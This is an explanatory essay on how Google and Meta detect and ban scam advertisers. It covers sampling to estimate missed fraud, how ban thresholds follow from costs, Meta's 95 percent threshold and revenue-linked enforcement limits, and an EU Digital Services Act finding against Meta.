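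Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reports that Google attributes the drop to greater precision. That may well be right, but suspensions would also fall if the system missed more bad advertisers.

A platform could estimate how many scams its detector misses by having people check a random sample of the ads it shows. If they found 50 scams in 10,000 ads, about 0.5 percent of the ads shown would be scams, give or take 0.14 percentage points. A second sample drawn from blocked ads would show what share were false alarms. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if somebody independent drew the samples.

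### Meta's 95 percent threshold

The Meta documents are the best public evidence of how a company sets its threshold. Horwitz reports that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95 percent probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta charged higher prices to advertisers that fell below the threshold but that it still considered likely scammers.

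If the scores were well calibrated, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers scoring 90 percent would be fraudsters, and Meta wouldn't ban any of them based on that score. By the cost formula for thresholds, 95 percent is the right cutoff only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as costly as leaving a fraudster in place. A wrongful ban can cost an honest business a lot of sales, so a high threshold can be reasonable. But victims bear most of the losses from missed fraud, so a platform that considers only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

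If a wrongful ban costs the platform $1,900 and a missed fraudster costs it $100, the threshold for a ban is 95 percent. If the platform were also required by law to repay $5,000 of victims' losses for each missed fraudster, the threshold would fall to 1,900/(1,900 + 5,100), or 27 percent, with no change to the detector. Carrier Management (2025), summarizing Reuters's reporting, cites an internal Meta estimate that liability rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion.

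Other documents that Horwitz describes suggest that revenue influenced enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. That difference is hard to explain by the probability of fraud alone.

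Meta disputes this account. Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 0.15 percent figure was part of a revenue projection, not a hard limit. He also said that the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The drop in reports is some evidence that the penalty worked, though it doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer victims.

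Regulators can make it more expensive for a platform to fail to stop scams. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies including verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams in bulk, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks. Banks could be especially helpful because they hear from victims of scams that the platform's detector missed. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).
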